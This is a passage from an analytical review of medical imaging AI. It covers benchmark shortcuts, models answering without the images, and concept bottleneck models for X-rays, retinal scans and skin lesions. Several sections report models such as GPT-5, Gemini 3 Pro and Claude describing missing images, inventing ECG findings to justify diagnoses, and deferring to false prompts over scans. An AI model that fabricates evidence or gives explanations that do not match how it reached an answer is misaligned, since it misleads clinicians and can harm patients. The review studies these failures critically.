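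The results with the image are good evidence that GPT-5 uses images. With all four wrong options replaced, it scored 20.0% without the picture and 90.9% with it. But this test is easy, because if the picture shows a rash and the wrong options are diseases of the lung, brain, eye and bowel, a model only has to recognise skin. GPT-5's 66.3% with the original options is a better measure of how well it could tell similar diseases apart.

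When Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", GPT-5's accuracy without the image rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. "Unknown" was the honest answer when the image was missing, but GPT-5 seems to have treated it as one more option to eliminate. Shuffling the original options lowered its accuracy without the image to 32.0%, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that it relied on their order. This evidence is weaker, because shuffling also raised its accuracy with the image by 4.6 points, which they attribute partly to random variation, and the 5.7-point drop could have the same cause.

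In another test, Gu and colleagues kept the text of 40 questions but replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers see this as evidence of brittle associations between images and answers.

But the result is also evidence that the models use the pictures. A model that ignored them would have given the same answers as before and scored at most about 17% on the altered questions. GPT-5 scored three times that, so it must often have changed its answer to fit the new picture. Its 32-point drop may mean that it had memorised some of the original questions or, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, that the new pictures were harder to interpret.

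### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

Asadi and colleagues, at Stanford, published a broader set of tests in March 2026. They ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical, and calculated a *mirage score* for each model and benchmark:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models' average scores were between 70% and 80%, and the medical benchmarks tended to have higher scores than the general ones.

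These percentages overstate how much the text reveals because they include lucky guesses. The radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, for example, has 430 yes-or-no questions in the version the study used. A model that was right 68% of the time with images would have a mirage score of 74% if it guessed at random without them. The figures also vary more than the averages suggest. In a later step of the same study, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 37.9% of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM, a medical exam benchmark, without images. That is about half of its 77.8% accuracy with images.

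Asadi and colleagues then trained a text-only model to answer questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of roughly 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They started with Qwen2.5, a small language model released about nine months before the benchmark, and trained it on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers, with the X-rays removed. On questions not included in its training, it outperformed every general image-and-text model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

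The text-only model can't be used to diagnose patients because it can't take X-rays as input. Like the program that detected pneumonia by identifying only the hospital, it shows that a model can score high on a particular test without detecting any sign of disease. It was also trained on 100,000 questions in the benchmark's style, training that radiologists normally don't have. In a clinic, a doctor doesn't give the model four possible answers, one of them already chosen from the patient's report.

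The result therefore discredits ReXVQA as a test of reading X-rays, but it doesn't show that any medical product, or even any other model with a high ReXVQA score, answers without using the images. Those other models may have based their answers on how the lungs looked.

General models have done worse on tasks without answer options, where such tricks are harder to use. Gu and colleagues compared chest X-ray reports written by several models with the radiologists' own, using RadGraph F1, where a higher score means closer agreement. GPT-5 scored 0.140, and the specialised model MedVERSA scored 0.273. In *Is ChatGPT-5 Ready for Mammogram VQA?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 was the best of the general models they tested on mammograms but trailed both human experts and models tuned for the task.

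### Repairing the benchmarks

Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this check misses some. GPT-5.1 usually did better when they left out the image without saying so than when they said it was missing and asked for a guess. They infer that the model has two ways of working and uses more of the hidden patterns when it proceeds as if there were an image. However, the guessing prompt also asked for a reason, which may have affected the scores. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that the model had learned something about how particular benchmarks are built.

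Their remedy, B-Clean, has three steps:

1. Run every model in the comparison without images.
2. Discard each question that at least one of them gets right.
3. Compare the models, now with images, on the questions that remain.

With three models, B-Clean removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77% of MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images. Many of those questions may have been removed because a model guessed correctly. If the text of a five-option benchmark revealed nothing about the answers, there would still be a 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, chance that at least one of three guessing models got a question right. B-Clean would therefore discard about half of the good questions.

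With images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on all of MicroVQA but only 15.4% on the questions that survived the filter. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 68.8% to 23.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 63.5% to 22.1%. These lower scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing. Some decline is inevitable because the filter keeps the questions whose text misled the models, but if the models could read the microscope images well, they should have scored much higher. On the remaining MedXpertQA-MM questions, they scored 39–52%.

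Another common fix is to balance the answers. *Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) contains 65,464 tests in which a model chooses between two captions for a medical image. The captions differ in one medical term, and the correct one appears in each position half the time. Four specialised medical models fell short of the expected accuracy, which is a bad sign, but passing would prove less because most of the wrong captions are medical nonsense, and a model could reject many of them without looking at the image.

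### Correct answers with faulty descriptions

A model that replies in text can also describe the image and explain its answer. This seems to show directly how it reached that answer, which an ordinary classifier does not do.

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) checked GPT-4V's explanations for its answers to 207 NEJM questions. They asked the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. It got 81.6% right, compared with 77.8% for doctors answering questions in their own specialties without outside help, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the doctors could look things up, they got 95.2%.

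The doctors then reviewed GPT-4V's explanations. Of the explanations for its 169 correct answers, about 60 (35.5%) had at least one flaw. The image description was faulty in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%.

Not every flaw means that GPT-4V reached its answer differently from a doctor. In one case it counted three CT images when there were two, which need not affect a diagnosis. Only one doctor judged each explanation in the main analysis, and in a smaller check, two doctors agreed only moderately about the image descriptions. The true rate of flawed explanations could be higher than 35.5%, since doctors who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws. Jin and colleagues did not review doctors' explanations in the same way, so it is unclear how often doctors are right for partly wrong reasons.

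A correct description of an image would not prove that the model used the image. A model writes its explanation one word at a time, choosing words that are likely to follow the earlier ones. If the question and answer options suggest pneumonia, the model is likely to describe a hazy patch in the lung, whether or not the X-ray shows one.

Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. GPT-5, when asked about a missing tissue slide, identified kidney and described its filtering units, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle and described its branching fibres. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed an acute stroke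 from a missing brain scan and named the artery involved.

In Felizzi and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini correctly diagnosed a heart block when given a blank image, and justified the diagnosis with details of an ECG it did not have. It probably got the diagnosis from the case history. A doctor who read only the explanation would have thought the diagnosis came from the ECG.

Answering without the image could matter in a hospital if an upload fails and the software reports findings anyway. When Gemini 3 Pro was repeatedly asked to diagnose missing scans, slides and skin photographs, it named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. The prompts falsely stated that there was one attachment, as a faulty system might. Consumer chat services detected missing images more often than the interfaces programmers use, but this advantage disappeared when the prompt mentioned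 an attachment.

Written reasoning may affect a model's answer, because any reasoning the model writes first becomes part of the input from which it produces its conclusion. But this does not show whether the reasoning came from the scan, the case history or the answer options. Gu and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on about 100 questions for every model except o4-mini. Their manual review also found correct answers supported by invented findings.

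Unlike a concept bottleneck model, a general model can give an answer that doesn't depend on the findings it describes. Its explanation, like a saliency map, can therefore suggest a cue to test but cannot confirm that the model used it.

### Newer models and misleading prompts

Developers have since replaced all the general models in these studies, and none of the studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The results for GPT-5 and GPT-4V may therefore be a poor guide to how current models use images. But as long as a model can outscore radiologists on ReXVQA without seeing the images, a high score on that benchmark is not evidence that a newer model reads X-rays well.

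Some newer models handle missing images worse than older ones. On the 175 questions that needed the image, GPT-5 was 20 points more accurate than GPT-4o with the image, but without it, GPT-5 answered where GPT-4o had declined. Asadi and colleagues also found that some newer versions described missing images more often than their predecessors.

The most recent evidence comes from November 2026 and uses GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released in March. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, compared it with Neuro-VL, a model they had trained on nearly a million brain and head scans from Michigan Medicine. They left the scan in place and put false information in the prompt. Some prompts assumed a disease in one of 320 scans that radiologists had reported as normal. Others gave a diagnosis or location for one of 246 brain MRI scans showing a glioma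 (a type of brain tumour) or an infarct (tissue killed by a stroke). The table shows how often each model's answer fitted the scan:

| Scan and prompt | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, neutral question | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Normal, prompt assumes a disease | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Normal, prompt assumes a disease and its location | 97.3% | 51.4% |
| Diseased, prompt gives the right diagnosis | 95.1% | 99.6% |
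| Diseased, prompt gives a wrong diagnosis | 90.2% | 44.5% |
| Diseased, prompt gives a wrong location | 91.5% | 57.7% |

A model that only repeated the prompt's diagnosis would score 100% when that diagnosis was right and 0% when it was wrong. GPT-5.4's scores of 99.6% and 44.5% suggest that it used both the scan and the prompt, and often followed the prompt when they conflicted. If tested only with correct prompts, it would have looked better than Neuro-VL. Less direct hints also misled it. When given a normal MRI scan and a history of fever and neurological symptoms, it described something like a pocket of pus.

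Neuro-VL's resistance to misleading text comes partly from specific training. Early versions were sensitive to the wording of questions and options, and tended to agree with false assumptions. Zhao and colleagues paired questions written for one patient's scan with another patient's scan, and trained the model to correct whatever no longer applied. The tests resemble this training, so Neuro-VL may do less well with other kinds of misleading text. But it had not simply learned to contradict the user, because it also gave the right diagnosis 95.1% of the time when the prompt was correct. It must have used the scan to do well with both correct and misleading prompts. Still, distinguishing a glioma from an infarct is only a small part of a neuroradiologist's work.

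Neuro-VL also beat GPT-5.4 by an average of 15.9 percentage points on NeuroBench, the researchers' own benchmark of 31,975 questions. This is weaker evidence that it reads scans better. Models from the GPT-5 family wrote many of the benchmark's questions from radiology reports, and they had written Neuro-VL's 740,000 original training examples in a similar way. Neuro-VL could have learned some of the patterns in such questions, as the text-only model did with ReXVQA. This is less likely for the outside datasets that had no reports, because their answers came from diagnostic labels and outlines of the diseased area. Running Neuro-VL on NeuroBench without the scans would show how much of its score depends on the text.

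Zhao and colleagues trained Neuro-VL to list the available scans and describe its findings before answering, partly to discourage it from relying on the wording of the question. They report that this improved its performance on unfamiliar data, but they caution that the written reasoning does not establish how the model reached its answer.

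## Requiring expert concepts, and the experiments in its favour

A concept bottleneck model computes its diagnosis only from its concept predictions. If each prediction measures the concept it is named after, a tag or a scanner's noise pattern cannot affect the diagnosis, so the model should perform more reliably at a new hospital. Several experiments support this, but few of them used new hospitals, and in some the improvement came largely from something other than the bottleneck.

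### From X-ray to concepts to grade

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived a design that programs for recognising faces and animals had used in 2009, before ordinary networks overtook them in accuracy. The model has two parts. The concept predictor g turns an image x into a list of concept scores, and f turns those scores into a diagnosis:

diagnosis = f(g(x))

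For knee arthritis, Koh and colleagues used ten scores that radiologists had recorded. They cover narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone), each on the inner and outer sides of the knee, with spurs and sclerosis scored separately for the thigh bone and the shin bone. The researchers compared three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the radiologists' scores from the image, and f learns to predict the diagnosis from the radiologists' scores. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
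- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, so it can adjust to g's typical mistakes.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, with loss = diagnosis loss + λ × concept loss.

The number λ sets how much weight the concepts get in joint training. If λ is very small, the concept scores can stop measuring the concepts they are named for. This allows leakage, in which the scores carry other information.

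To see a bottleneck at work, take a simplified model with three concepts, each scored from 0 to 3, and a weighted sum for f:

grade = 0.8 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs + 0.2 × sclerosis

For one X-ray, g predicts 1.0 for narrowing, 2.0 for spurs and 0.5 for sclerosis. The grade is 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.9. A doctor sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes the spur score to 0, and the grade falls to 0.9.

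This correction works because the diagnosis is computed only from the predicted concepts. Some networks instead predict both the concepts and the diagnosis directly from the same internal features, so changing a concept prediction does not change the diagnosis.

### Accuracy on knees, robustness on birds

Koh and colleagues used the same collection of knee X-rays as the knee pain study, with 36,369 observations. Their models predicted the radiologists' arthritis grade on a scale from 0 to 3, with the two lowest Kellgren–Lawrence grades merged. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the true grade:

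| Model | Error, in grades |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck, sequential or joint | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, independent | 0.435 |
| Predicts concepts too, but has no bottleneck | 0.425 |
| Standard network | 0.441 |

A difference of 0.023 of a grade would hardly matter to a patient. But the interpretable model was no less accurate, even though many researchers had assumed it would have to be. The network without a bottleneck achieved about two-thirds of the improvement, so much of the benefit may have come from the extra labels. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, points out that those labels are expensive because experts have to record every concept as well as the diagnosis.

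The bottleneck did save on the number of X-rays. With about a quarter of the data, the sequential model performed about as well as the standard network did with all of it. Koh and colleagues explain why this can happen with a simplified case in which every relationship is linear. They compare how far each model's squared error exceeds the lowest possible as the training set becomes large:

excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard ≤ [(k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

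k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input values, and σ_C² and σ_Y² are the amounts of noise in the concepts and in the diagnosis. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and four times as much noise in the diagnosis as in the concepts, the ratio is at most (0.04 + 1)/5, or about 0.21. The bottleneck does better because it learns from the less noisy concept labels and then has only ten numbers to combine. This argument assumes that the test data resemble the training data, so it doesn't cover new hospitals.

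The researchers also simulated a doctor's corrections by replacing predicted scores with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In a joint model with λ set to only 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error, because f had learned to use scores that did not match the real concepts.

Arthritis grading suits a bottleneck unusually well because radiologists assign the grade by looking at these same findings. A short list of concepts therefore contains most of the information needed to assign it, and each correction supplies part of the answer. For a disease with a less complete list of signs, a bottleneck could lose more accuracy and a correction could help less.

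Koh and colleagues tested robustness on birds rather than patients. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each of 200 species had its own type of background, so robins might always appear against the sky. In the test, the researchers shuffled the backgrounds. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the independent and joint bottleneck models each misidentified 48.2%. On the original photographs, the standard network did better, with an error of 17.5% compared with 24.0% for the independent model and 19.9% for the joint one.

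The bottleneck helped because many species share an attribute such as a black wing. The training images therefore showed black wings against many backgrounds, and the concept predictor gained little by using the background as a cue. Medical data may lack this variety. Suppose half the training films show pneumonia and come from hospital A, while the other half are healthy and come from hospital B. A hazy patch appears in 80% of the pneumonia films and 10% of the healthy ones. A predictor that marks haze as present in every film from A and absent in every film from B will be right 85% of the time. The concept predictor could then learn to identify the hospital instead of the haze, and the diagnosis would rely on that shortcut even though the concept was labelled "haze". Koh and colleagues caution that an arbitrary set of concepts need not make a model more robust.

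### A retinal system repaired for a new scanner

An earlier medical system had shown a different advantage of splitting a model in two. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses reflected infrared light to build a three-dimensional picture of the retina. The first network turned each scan into a map that assigned every point to one of 15 classes, covering normal tissue, signs of disease and image artefacts. The second network received only the map and recommended how urgently to refer the patient. The tissue map restricts the diagnosis in the same way as a list of named findings would.

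The mapping network learned from 877 scans in which people had outlined the tissues by hand, usually on about three of the 128 slices. The diagnosis network learned from the maps of 14,884 scans with known outcomes. The system recommended the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 new patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. When given only the scan, as the system was, the two best of eight experts were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%.

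The researchers then tried scans from other manufacturers' machines:

| Scanner | Test set | Mapping network | Wrong referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon (original) | 997 patients | Original | 5.5% |
| Heidelberg Spectralis | 116 patients | Original | 46.6% |
| Heidelberg Spectralis | 116 patients | Retrained with 152 added scans | 3.4% |
| Zeiss Cirrus | 61 scans | Original | 16.4% |
| Zeiss Cirrus | 61 scans | Retrained with 6 added scans | 9.8% |

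The intermediate map did not prevent errors when the scanner changed. The mapping network misclassified the unfamiliar look of the Heidelberg scans as extra layers of the retina, so the diagnosis network received bad maps. But the problem was easy to locate and repair. People outlined the tissues in 152 Heidelberg scans, and the researchers retrained the mapping network on these and the original 877. They left the diagnosis network unchanged and needed no new diagnoses. The retrained system was wrong for four of the 116 patients, while five retina specialists, who also had other images and clinical notes, were each wrong for two to four.

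The system could also have warned its users, because De Fauw and colleagues had trained five copies of the mapping network, and the five maps differed strongly on the Heidelberg scans. After retraining, the maps were similar for most structures.

A single network trained to go directly from scan to referral also had an error of 5.5% on the original scanner. Using the map therefore did not reduce accuracy there, but the comparison does not show whether the single network would have done worse on the Heidelberg scans, or how many labelled scans it would have taken to restore its accuracy. The same hospital group used both scanners, so the fix was shown to work for a new machine but not for a new population of patients.

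### Concepts from medical literature

The most detailed evidence that a bottleneck can reduce reliance on shortcuts in medical images comes from KnoBo, short for Knowledge-enhanced Bottlenecks. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built it for chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, in four steps:

1. **Collect concepts.** A search program retrieves passages about a disease from 5.5 million articles in PubMed, the medical literature database. GPT-4 turns them into yes-or-no questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" The questions must be answerable from the image and must not name the disease. Each new question then serves as another search query.
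2. **Label examples.** For each concept, a language model reads about 2,000 radiology reports from the MIMIC-CXR collection and decides whether each one mentions the finding. No radiologist has to label the images.
3. **Train detectors.** A simple classifier for each concept learns to predict those labels from the numbers that a pretrained vision network produces for the X-ray. The researchers keep the 150 concepts that the detectors predict best.
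4. **Combine the concepts.** A weighted sum of the 150 probabilities gives the diagnosis. Only this step uses the data for the diagnostic task.

Training the detectors on a separate collection, MIMIC-CXR, avoids the problem with the hazy patches. If that collection includes haze in many kinds of patient, a shortcut in the diagnostic data cannot cause the detector to confuse signs of a particular hospital with haze.

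The weights could still go wrong. In skewed data, a finding that argues against a disease might happen to accompany it. KnoBo therefore has a *prior* on the weights, a penalty for departing from medical knowledge. A language model states whether each concept should count for (+1) or against (−1) each diagnosis. The penalty is

prior loss = average of |tanh(w) − w_prior|

where tanh squeezes any weight w into the range from −1 to 1. If a concept should count for the disease, a weight of 2 costs 0.04, while a weight of −1 costs 1.76. Training minimises this penalty together with the usual loss for wrong diagnoses, so the data can overrule the prior, but only at a price.

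There was no collection of skin lesion images with reports, so the researchers had GPT-4V caption 56,590 images. The skin lesion detectors therefore learned from another model's descriptions rather than from doctors'.

### Reversing the confounder

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues built ten tests, five for each type of image. In each one, a confounder predicts the label perfectly during training, and the link between them is reversed in the out-of-domain test. In the age test, for example, one class of training X-rays ("no finding" or "has findings") comes only from patients aged 30 or under, and the other only from patients aged 60 or over. The age groups are swapped in the out-of-domain test. A model that recognised only age would score 100% in-domain and 0% out-of-domain.

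The main comparison is with a large vision network that had seen the same medical images and reports before the researchers trained all of it on the skewed data. Out-of-domain accuracy was as follows, with a third model that learned from KnoBo's concept labels but had no bottleneck:

| Confounder | Ordinary network | Concept data, no bottleneck | KnoBo |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray: sex | 30.9% | 74.3% | 78.6% |
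| X-ray: age | 3.2% | 53.8% | 38.8% |
| X-ray: position | 2.7% | 39.0% | 45.3% |
| X-ray: race | 48.2% | 76.4% | 79.0% |
| X-ray: data source | 0.1% | 31.8% | 52.3% |
| Skin: sex | 69.0% | 78.3% | 79.7% |
| Skin: age | 61.3% | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| Skin: body site | 38.3% | 50.2% | 58.8% |
| Skin: skin colour | 59.2% | 73.1% | 75.8% |
| Skin: hospital | 10.0% | 27.9% | 77.5% |

On average, KnoBo raised out-of-domain accuracy from 17.0% to 58.8% on X-rays and from 47.6% to 70.5% on skin images. (The published summary figure is 70.5%, but the five skin results in the table average 71.9%.) In-domain accuracy fell from 96.7% to 89.7% on X-rays and from 95.6% to 86.0% on skin images. Some of that fall is desirable, since a model can score higher in-domain by using the shortcut.

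On ordinary data, with no planted link, KnoBo scored 73.1% on X-rays, compared with 70.2% for the ordinary network. On skin images, KnoBo scored 78.1%, compared with 84.3% for the ordinary network. The researchers attribute the lower score on skin images to the weaker data for training the detectors.

All the tests have two equally common classes, so tossing a coin would score 50%. KnoBo's 38.8% on age is clearly worse than that. Its 45.3% on position is also below 50%, although with only 300 test images this difference could be chance. A simple calculation shows how strongly the confounder still affects the model. Suppose it decides a share q of the answers, and the model is right for a fraction a of the rest. Then

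in-domain accuracy = q + (1 − q)a
out-of-domain accuracy = (1 − q)a

and the difference between them is q. For age, KnoBo's in-domain accuracy was 88.8%, so q is 50%. For the ordinary network it is 94%. On this reckoning, KnoBo cut the influence of age roughly in half, and age still decided half of its answers.

Information about age could get through the bottleneck even if every detector worked perfectly. An older patient is more likely to have an enlarged heart or a worn spine, so accurate concept scores reveal something about age. The researchers did not test whether this happened. The problem is clearer when a concept itself describes the confounder. Medical students who reviewed 300 of the generated concepts marked some as irrelevant to diagnosis, including whether a lesion was on the extremities and whether it involved the face and scalp. In the body-site test, the confounder was whether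 the lesion was on the head or an extremity, so a bottleneck with such a concept would give the classifier the shortcut directly.

### Where KnoBo's improvement came from

KnoBo differs from the ordinary network in several ways at once. The comparison models help to separate them:

| Model | X-ray in-domain | X-ray out-of-domain | Skin in-domain | Skin out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, fully trained on skewed data | 96.7% | 17.0% | 95.6% | 47.6% |
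| Same network frozen, only a last layer trained | 95.2% | 30.7% | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| KnoBo's concepts plus an unrestricted side path | 95.2% | 30.6% | 92.2% | 52.0% |
| Bottleneck with concepts chosen using skewed data | 93.5% | 34.8% | 89.9% | 51.4% |
| KnoBo's concept data, no bottleneck | 86.9% | 55.1% | 88.9% | 59.1% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 86.0% | 70.5% |

Freezing the network accounts for the rise from 17.0% to 30.7% on X-rays. It limits how much the model can learn from the skewed data and requires no concepts.

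Most of the remaining rise came with the concept data. The researchers retrained the vision network to match images with KnoBo's concept labels, then trained an ordinary last layer on the skewed data. Although this model could use any feature, it reached 55.1% on X-rays, only 3.7 points below KnoBo. So on X-rays, most of KnoBo's improvement seems to come from learning about real findings in a large, separate collection, rather than from requiring the diagnosis to be based on them.

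KnoBo's larger lead on skin images, 11.4 points, comes almost entirely from the hospital test, in which it scored 77.5% and the model without a bottleneck scored 27.9%. Its average lead in the other four skin tests is 3.6 points. KnoBo also led by 20.5 points in the X-ray test that reversed the data source, but it was 15 points behind the model without a bottleneck in the X-ray age test. The bottleneck thus helped most against traces of where an image came from, which a hospital buying a model from elsewhere would worry about most, and did little against traits of the patient.

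Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the bottleneck. KnoBo also had the prior on its weights and kept its vision network frozen, whereas the other model retrained its network on the concept labels. KnoBo was also more accurate on ordinary X-rays (73.1% compared with 67.0%), so it may have been the better model for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

The model with a side path had KnoBo's list of concepts but could add any other information from the image to its answer. It scored 30.6% on X-rays, the same as the frozen network without concepts. This suggests that giving a classifier the right concepts doesn't help if it can still use the shortcut. However, instead of using KnoBo's detectors, the side-path model scored each concept with a network trained to pair images with text, which measured how closely the image matched the words of the question. When KnoBo scored concepts this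 way, its combined score over the reversed and ordinary tests dropped from 73.7% to 69.9% on X-rays, barely above the side-path model's 68.8%, and from 78.2% to 73.4% on skin images, below the side-path model's 76.9%. Poor concept scores may therefore explain part of the side-path model's failure. Adding a side path to KnoBo's own detectors would test this.

Another comparison model had a strict bottleneck, but it chose its concepts using the skewed data and scored them by the same matching method. It reached 34.8% on X-rays, so a bottleneck without well-trained detectors gave little protection.

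The medical literature contributed less than the paper's title implies. When GPT-4 wrote the concepts without reading any documents, average accuracy over the in-domain and out-of-domain X-ray tests was 72.9%, compared with 74.3% when it used PubMed. On skin images, accuracy was 78.4% without documents and 78.3% with them. GPT-4's training data presumably already covered the standard signs. The prior on the weights raised the combined X-ray score by two points and had almost no effect on skin images.

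These results support concept training as a defence against a strong, known shortcut. They are weaker evidence that it would help in new hospitals, because the researchers created each reversal by selecting images. Even in the hospital tests, both hospitals had supplied training images. Real hospitals also differ in many ways at once.

### Smaller gains on outside datasets

*In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) tested a less strict requirement on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Its method, LCRReg, uses a penalty rather than a bottleneck. The penalty encourages the network's internal numbers to line up with an expert concept, in this case microaneurysms, the tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease.

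LCRReg finds the concept's direction with a simple classifier, as TCAV does. To make examples for it, the researchers cut microaneurysms out of annotated photographs and pasted them onto healthy retinas. For comparison they pasted healthy patches onto the same retinas. Since both sets contain pasted patches, they should differ only in the microaneurysms. In one version, the penalty is

penalty = 1 − cos θ

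where θ is the angle between the network's internal numbers for an image and the concept direction. The penalty is 0 if they line up and 1 if they are at right angles.

The researchers planted markers that correlated with the diagnosis in training and reversed the correlation in the test. LCRReg did substantially better than the ordinary network, but only with settings taken from an earlier experiment on coloured shapes. When they chose the settings on data with the same correlation as the training set, as a developer unaware of the shortcut would, LCRReg brought little improvement, because the best-scoring settings were those that let the network use the markers.

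They then trained on one public collection and tested on five others, with no planted markers. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which 50% is chance:

| Model | Original collection | Average of five others |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.8% | 57.2% |
| With LCRReg | 94.7% | 58.3% |
| Concepts plus a side path | 96.4% | 59.8% |
| Concepts, side path and LCRReg | 95.2% | 61.2% |

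The ordinary network lost almost 40 points on the new collections, and LCRReg recovered about one point. Corbetta and colleagues report that the improvement is statistically significant, but a model with a balanced accuracy of 58% is not useful. The model with a side path did better than LCRReg here, whereas in KnoBo's X-ray tests such a path removed all the benefit. The original collection may differ from the others less in its shortcuts than in its cameras, image quality and how doctors graded the disease, and a side path would not necessarily worsen those problems.

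Strict bottleneck models also lose accuracy on images from new sources. In *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, He, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained several on images of either skin or white blood cells. One skin model's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 65.7% on a second collection with more varied skin tones and rarer diseases. One blood cell model's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 37.4%. The cell fluid looked mostly blue in the training images but pink in the new ones because the laboratories used different stains, so a concept such as the fluid's colour no longer meant the same thing. Training the models to follow clinical knowledge about which concepts matter lowered accuracy on the new data in four of six comparisons, most sharply for that blood cell model, from 37.4% to 16.7%. He, Tang and colleagues did not compare their models with ordinary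 networks, whose accuracy might have fallen just as far.

As with the retinal scanner, the concepts made a partial repair possible. Using only four labelled images per class from the new collection, the researchers identified concepts that behaved differently there, switched off the misleading ones and strengthened useful ones that had become too weak. Accuracy on the new collection rose from 65.7% to 70.3% for the skin model and from 37.4% to 55.0% for the blood cell model, while accuracy on the original data barely changed. Ordinary retraining on the same images raised the blood cell model's accuracy to 75.7% on the new collection but reduced it to 63.0% on the original.

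### Tests from 2026

The largest recent improvement comes from an internal test. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, had a radiologist specify which of 11 findings each disease can cause. Their model, XpertCausal, first calculates how likely a finding would be if the patient had certain diseases:

P(finding) = 1 − (1 − leak) × product of (1 − strength) over the diseases present

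The leak covers findings with no listed cause. If the leak is 0.05, and pneumonia and heart failure produce opacities with strengths of 0.6 and 0.3, a patient with both diseases has a 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 73% chance of showing opacities. The model then uses Bayes' rule to infer the probable diseases from the findings on the X-ray.

On MIMIC-CXR, XpertCausal's AUC was 0.797, compared with 0.683 for a standard network of the same type. A version that learned the links between diseases and findings from data scored 0.763, and a simpler bottleneck model scored 0.736. The three concept-based models used the same concept predictor, so the radiologist's links seem to have helped. But the concept labels and the diagnoses were both extracted from the same reports using lists of phrases, which makes the concepts unusually good predictors of the diagnosis. The test films also came from the same collection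 as the training films, so the result does not show whether the advantage would hold at another hospital.

Other work from 2026 did use outside data, but mostly without comparing the model to a similar one that lacked the concepts. *RadPRISM* describes a chest X-ray model that learned 19 concepts from structured reports at a Munich hospital. On X-rays from Stanford, its AUC averaged 0.025 below that of a rival image-and-text model across ten findings. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* reports that restricting tissue-slide classifiers to concepts lowered AUC by about two points on average, and that its interpretable models transferred to an outside cohort. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* cites an earlier lung cancer model that predicted radiological signs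 alongside the diagnosis, with an AUC of about 0.99 on a public collection and 0.923 at an independent institution. That external result is good, but it doesn't show how a similar model without the concepts would have done.

*Beyond Explanation*, from October 2026, comes closer to a direct test. It trained models on 361 ovarian ultrasound samples from the Mayo Clinic and tested them on 164 similar samples and 644 out-of-distribution ones. On the out-of-distribution samples, the concept bottleneck model performed about as well as the ordinary models. Its accuracy improved noticeably only after the researchers intervened on its concepts and refined it further. The bottleneck by itself did not make the model more robust; as in the retinal system, the benefit came from being able to correct the intermediate step.

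## Why concept requirements can fail, and how other remedies compare

Even when a model must base its diagnosis on a list of named concept scores, a score may not measure the finding it is named after, or may also measure something else, and the list may leave out findings the diagnosis needs.

### A detector with its own shortcut

Radiologists often recognise a collapsed lung by the pleural line, the thin edge of the lung where it has come away from the chest wall. Suppose a developer trains a detector for this concept on old hospital films. Many films with a pleural line also show a chest drain, because doctors had already treated the patient, so the detector can perform well by finding the drain. The model then bases its diagnosis on a score called "pleural line", and anyone who checks the explanation sees a proper radiological reason. That makes the shortcut harder to notice than in an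 ordinary network, which produces no explanation. A doctor can correct the score on one film, but the detector will keep making the same mistake on others.

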